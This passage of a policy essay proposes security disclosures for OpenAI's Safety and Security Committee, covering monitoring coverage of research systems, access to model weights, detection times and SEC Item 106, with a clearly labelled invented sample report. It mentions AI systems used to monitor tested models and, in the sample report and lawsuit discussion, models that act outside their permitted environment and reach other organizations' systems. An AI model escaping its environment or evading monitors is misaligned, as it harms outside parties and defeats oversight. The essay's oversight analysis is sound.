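| Time to detect and contain | The median and the slowest case in the past six months | Times for each kind of attack |
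| Access to model weights | The total number of accounts, including software | Names, roles and approval routes |
| The committee's decisions | Requests received, refused and approved with conditions | Plans that reveal unreleased products or defenses |
| Staffing | Whether analysts are on duty at all hours | How many are on duty at a given time |

Unfavorable figures are the hardest to handle. If only 40 percent of tests had monitoring, publishing the figure might encourage an attack, but this is also when the public would most want to know. The committee could postpone the figure for six months while the company fixed the problem, as long as it said that it was withholding a figure and when it would publish it. Managers may consider a figure dangerous because it embarrasses them, so the committee should decide what to withhold, with advice from security staff. It could follow SB 53's example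 by describing each redaction and keeping the full text.

Published figures can also mislead, because managers could raise the coverage rate by reclassifying unmonitored machines as something other than research systems. Keeping the definitions fixed for several years or using an outside auditor would limit this. The figures should also separate automated monitoring from human review, since even a 99 percent coverage rate would be less reassuring if nobody read the alerts. Johnson reported that METR and similar groups have testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

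A newer objection is that the lawsuit may lead OpenAI's lawyers to conclude that publishing less is safer, since California used the company's own disclosures to build its case. This objection has some force, because much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from voluntary reports. But the state complains that OpenAI's statements were reassuring and wrong, and an accurate, clearly defined figure is harder to attack as deceptive than a phrase like "robust monitoring". The 80 incidents that OpenAI did not disclose were also investigated anyway.

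### A model from securities law

Item 106 of Regulation S-K, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, requires listed companies to describe in their annual reports how their boards oversee security. The SEC's first draft asked for policies and procedures, but the final rule asks for a description of "processes", partly to avoid forcing companies to publish operational details that attackers could use.

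OpenAI was not a listed company in November 2026, so Item 106 did not apply to it. Much of what the rule asks for is already public anyway:

| What Item 106 asks for | What is public about OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Any board committee that oversees cyber risk | The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board |
| How that committee learns about the risks | Briefings, technical reports and contact with staff, described in general terms in 2024 |
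| Which managers are responsible, and their expertise | A chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who held the same job at Palantir |
| Whether those managers report to the board or committee | Company leaders brief the committee, but it is unclear whether Stuckey does |
| Whether the company uses outside assessors | Yes, including auditors and a firm that simulates attacks |
| Whether cyber threats have materially affected the business, or are reasonably likely to | Long accounts of incidents, but no such assessment |

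OpenAI could come close to meeting the SEC's Item 106 by putting these facts on one page. The standard is low, since a company can meet it with a committee that meets once a year and never objects to anything. The SEC's original proposal would also have required companies to disclose how often their directors discussed cyber risk and whether any of them had expertise in it, but the SEC dropped both requirements from the final rule. Christiano's and Nakasone's backgrounds are public. The committee should also disclose how often it discusses security, which is not public.

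The rule also protects investors, while the committee's duty is to the nonprofit's mission. Item 106 covers threats to a company's own systems and data, so an attack by OpenAI's agents on somebody else would matter under the rule mainly if it led to costs or lost business for OpenAI. The committee would have to add a section on harm to outsiders, the harm California is suing over.

Item 106 is useful because it makes a company answer the same questions every year in a document for which it is legally responsible, so a missing answer is easy to spot. OpenAI may soon have to comply, because it reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain. It would then have to explain to investors how its board oversees security when the specialist committee belongs to another board.

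### What a committee report could look like

The following is an illustration. The committee did not write it, and all the events and figures are invented.

> **Safety and Security Committee: report on security, January to June 2027.** We met seven times, twice without managers present, and the chief information security officer briefed us at five meetings. Our two full-time staff report only to us. On 30 June, 85 accounts, including 12 that belong to software, could copy unreleased model weights, down from 140 on 1 January. Twelve exceptions to the access rules had been open for more than 90 days, down from 31. Ninety-six percent of research systems sent logs to the security team, up from 91 percent. The median time from the start of an intrusion to an alert was 22 minutes. The slowest case took nine days because one system had stopped sending logs. Staff recorded 14 cases in which a model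 acted outside its permitted environment. Three reached other organizations' systems, and the company informed all three owners. Managers told us about two of these three cases within a day and the third after 16 days, which was too long, and they must now inform our chair within 24 hours. The company asked for our approval 19 times. We approved 14 requests, approved three with conditions and refused two, including a plan to resume testing before staff had replaced shared credentials. Outside testers reported 11 serious weaknesses. The company has fixed eight, and the other three are overdue. We have left out one coverage figure because publishing it now would help an attacker, and we will publish it in our next report. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the full text.

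An intruder would gain very little from this page. He would learn that three weaknesses remained open, which he could have guessed, but not where they were. A reader could see that managers had told the committee about one incident too late, and could check six months later whether that had improved.

The number of refusals is informative only alongside the number of requests. Two refusals out of 19 requests suggest that the company asks for approval regularly and is sometimes refused. If the committee reported no refusals, the plans may all have been sound, managers may have dropped the bad ones after an informal conversation, or nobody may have asked for approval. A real report should also count the delays that the committee causes just by requesting more data.

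The report should include the slowest detection time because a median can obscure a serious failure. If analysts caught 30 intrusions in 20 minutes each and missed another for two months, the median would still be 20 minutes.

The committee has no known staff and would need help to produce such a report. It could request help under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, and if the company and the nonprofit disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Two analysts and an outside auditor would be a small request. The memorandum doesn't prevent the committee from publishing, but its members must keep the company's secrets and would probably need the agreement of the nonprofit's board.

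While California's case is open, OpenAI's lawyers will probably advise the committee against describing individual incidents. The committee could still publish how often it meets, who briefs it, how many staff it has and how many requests it has refused.
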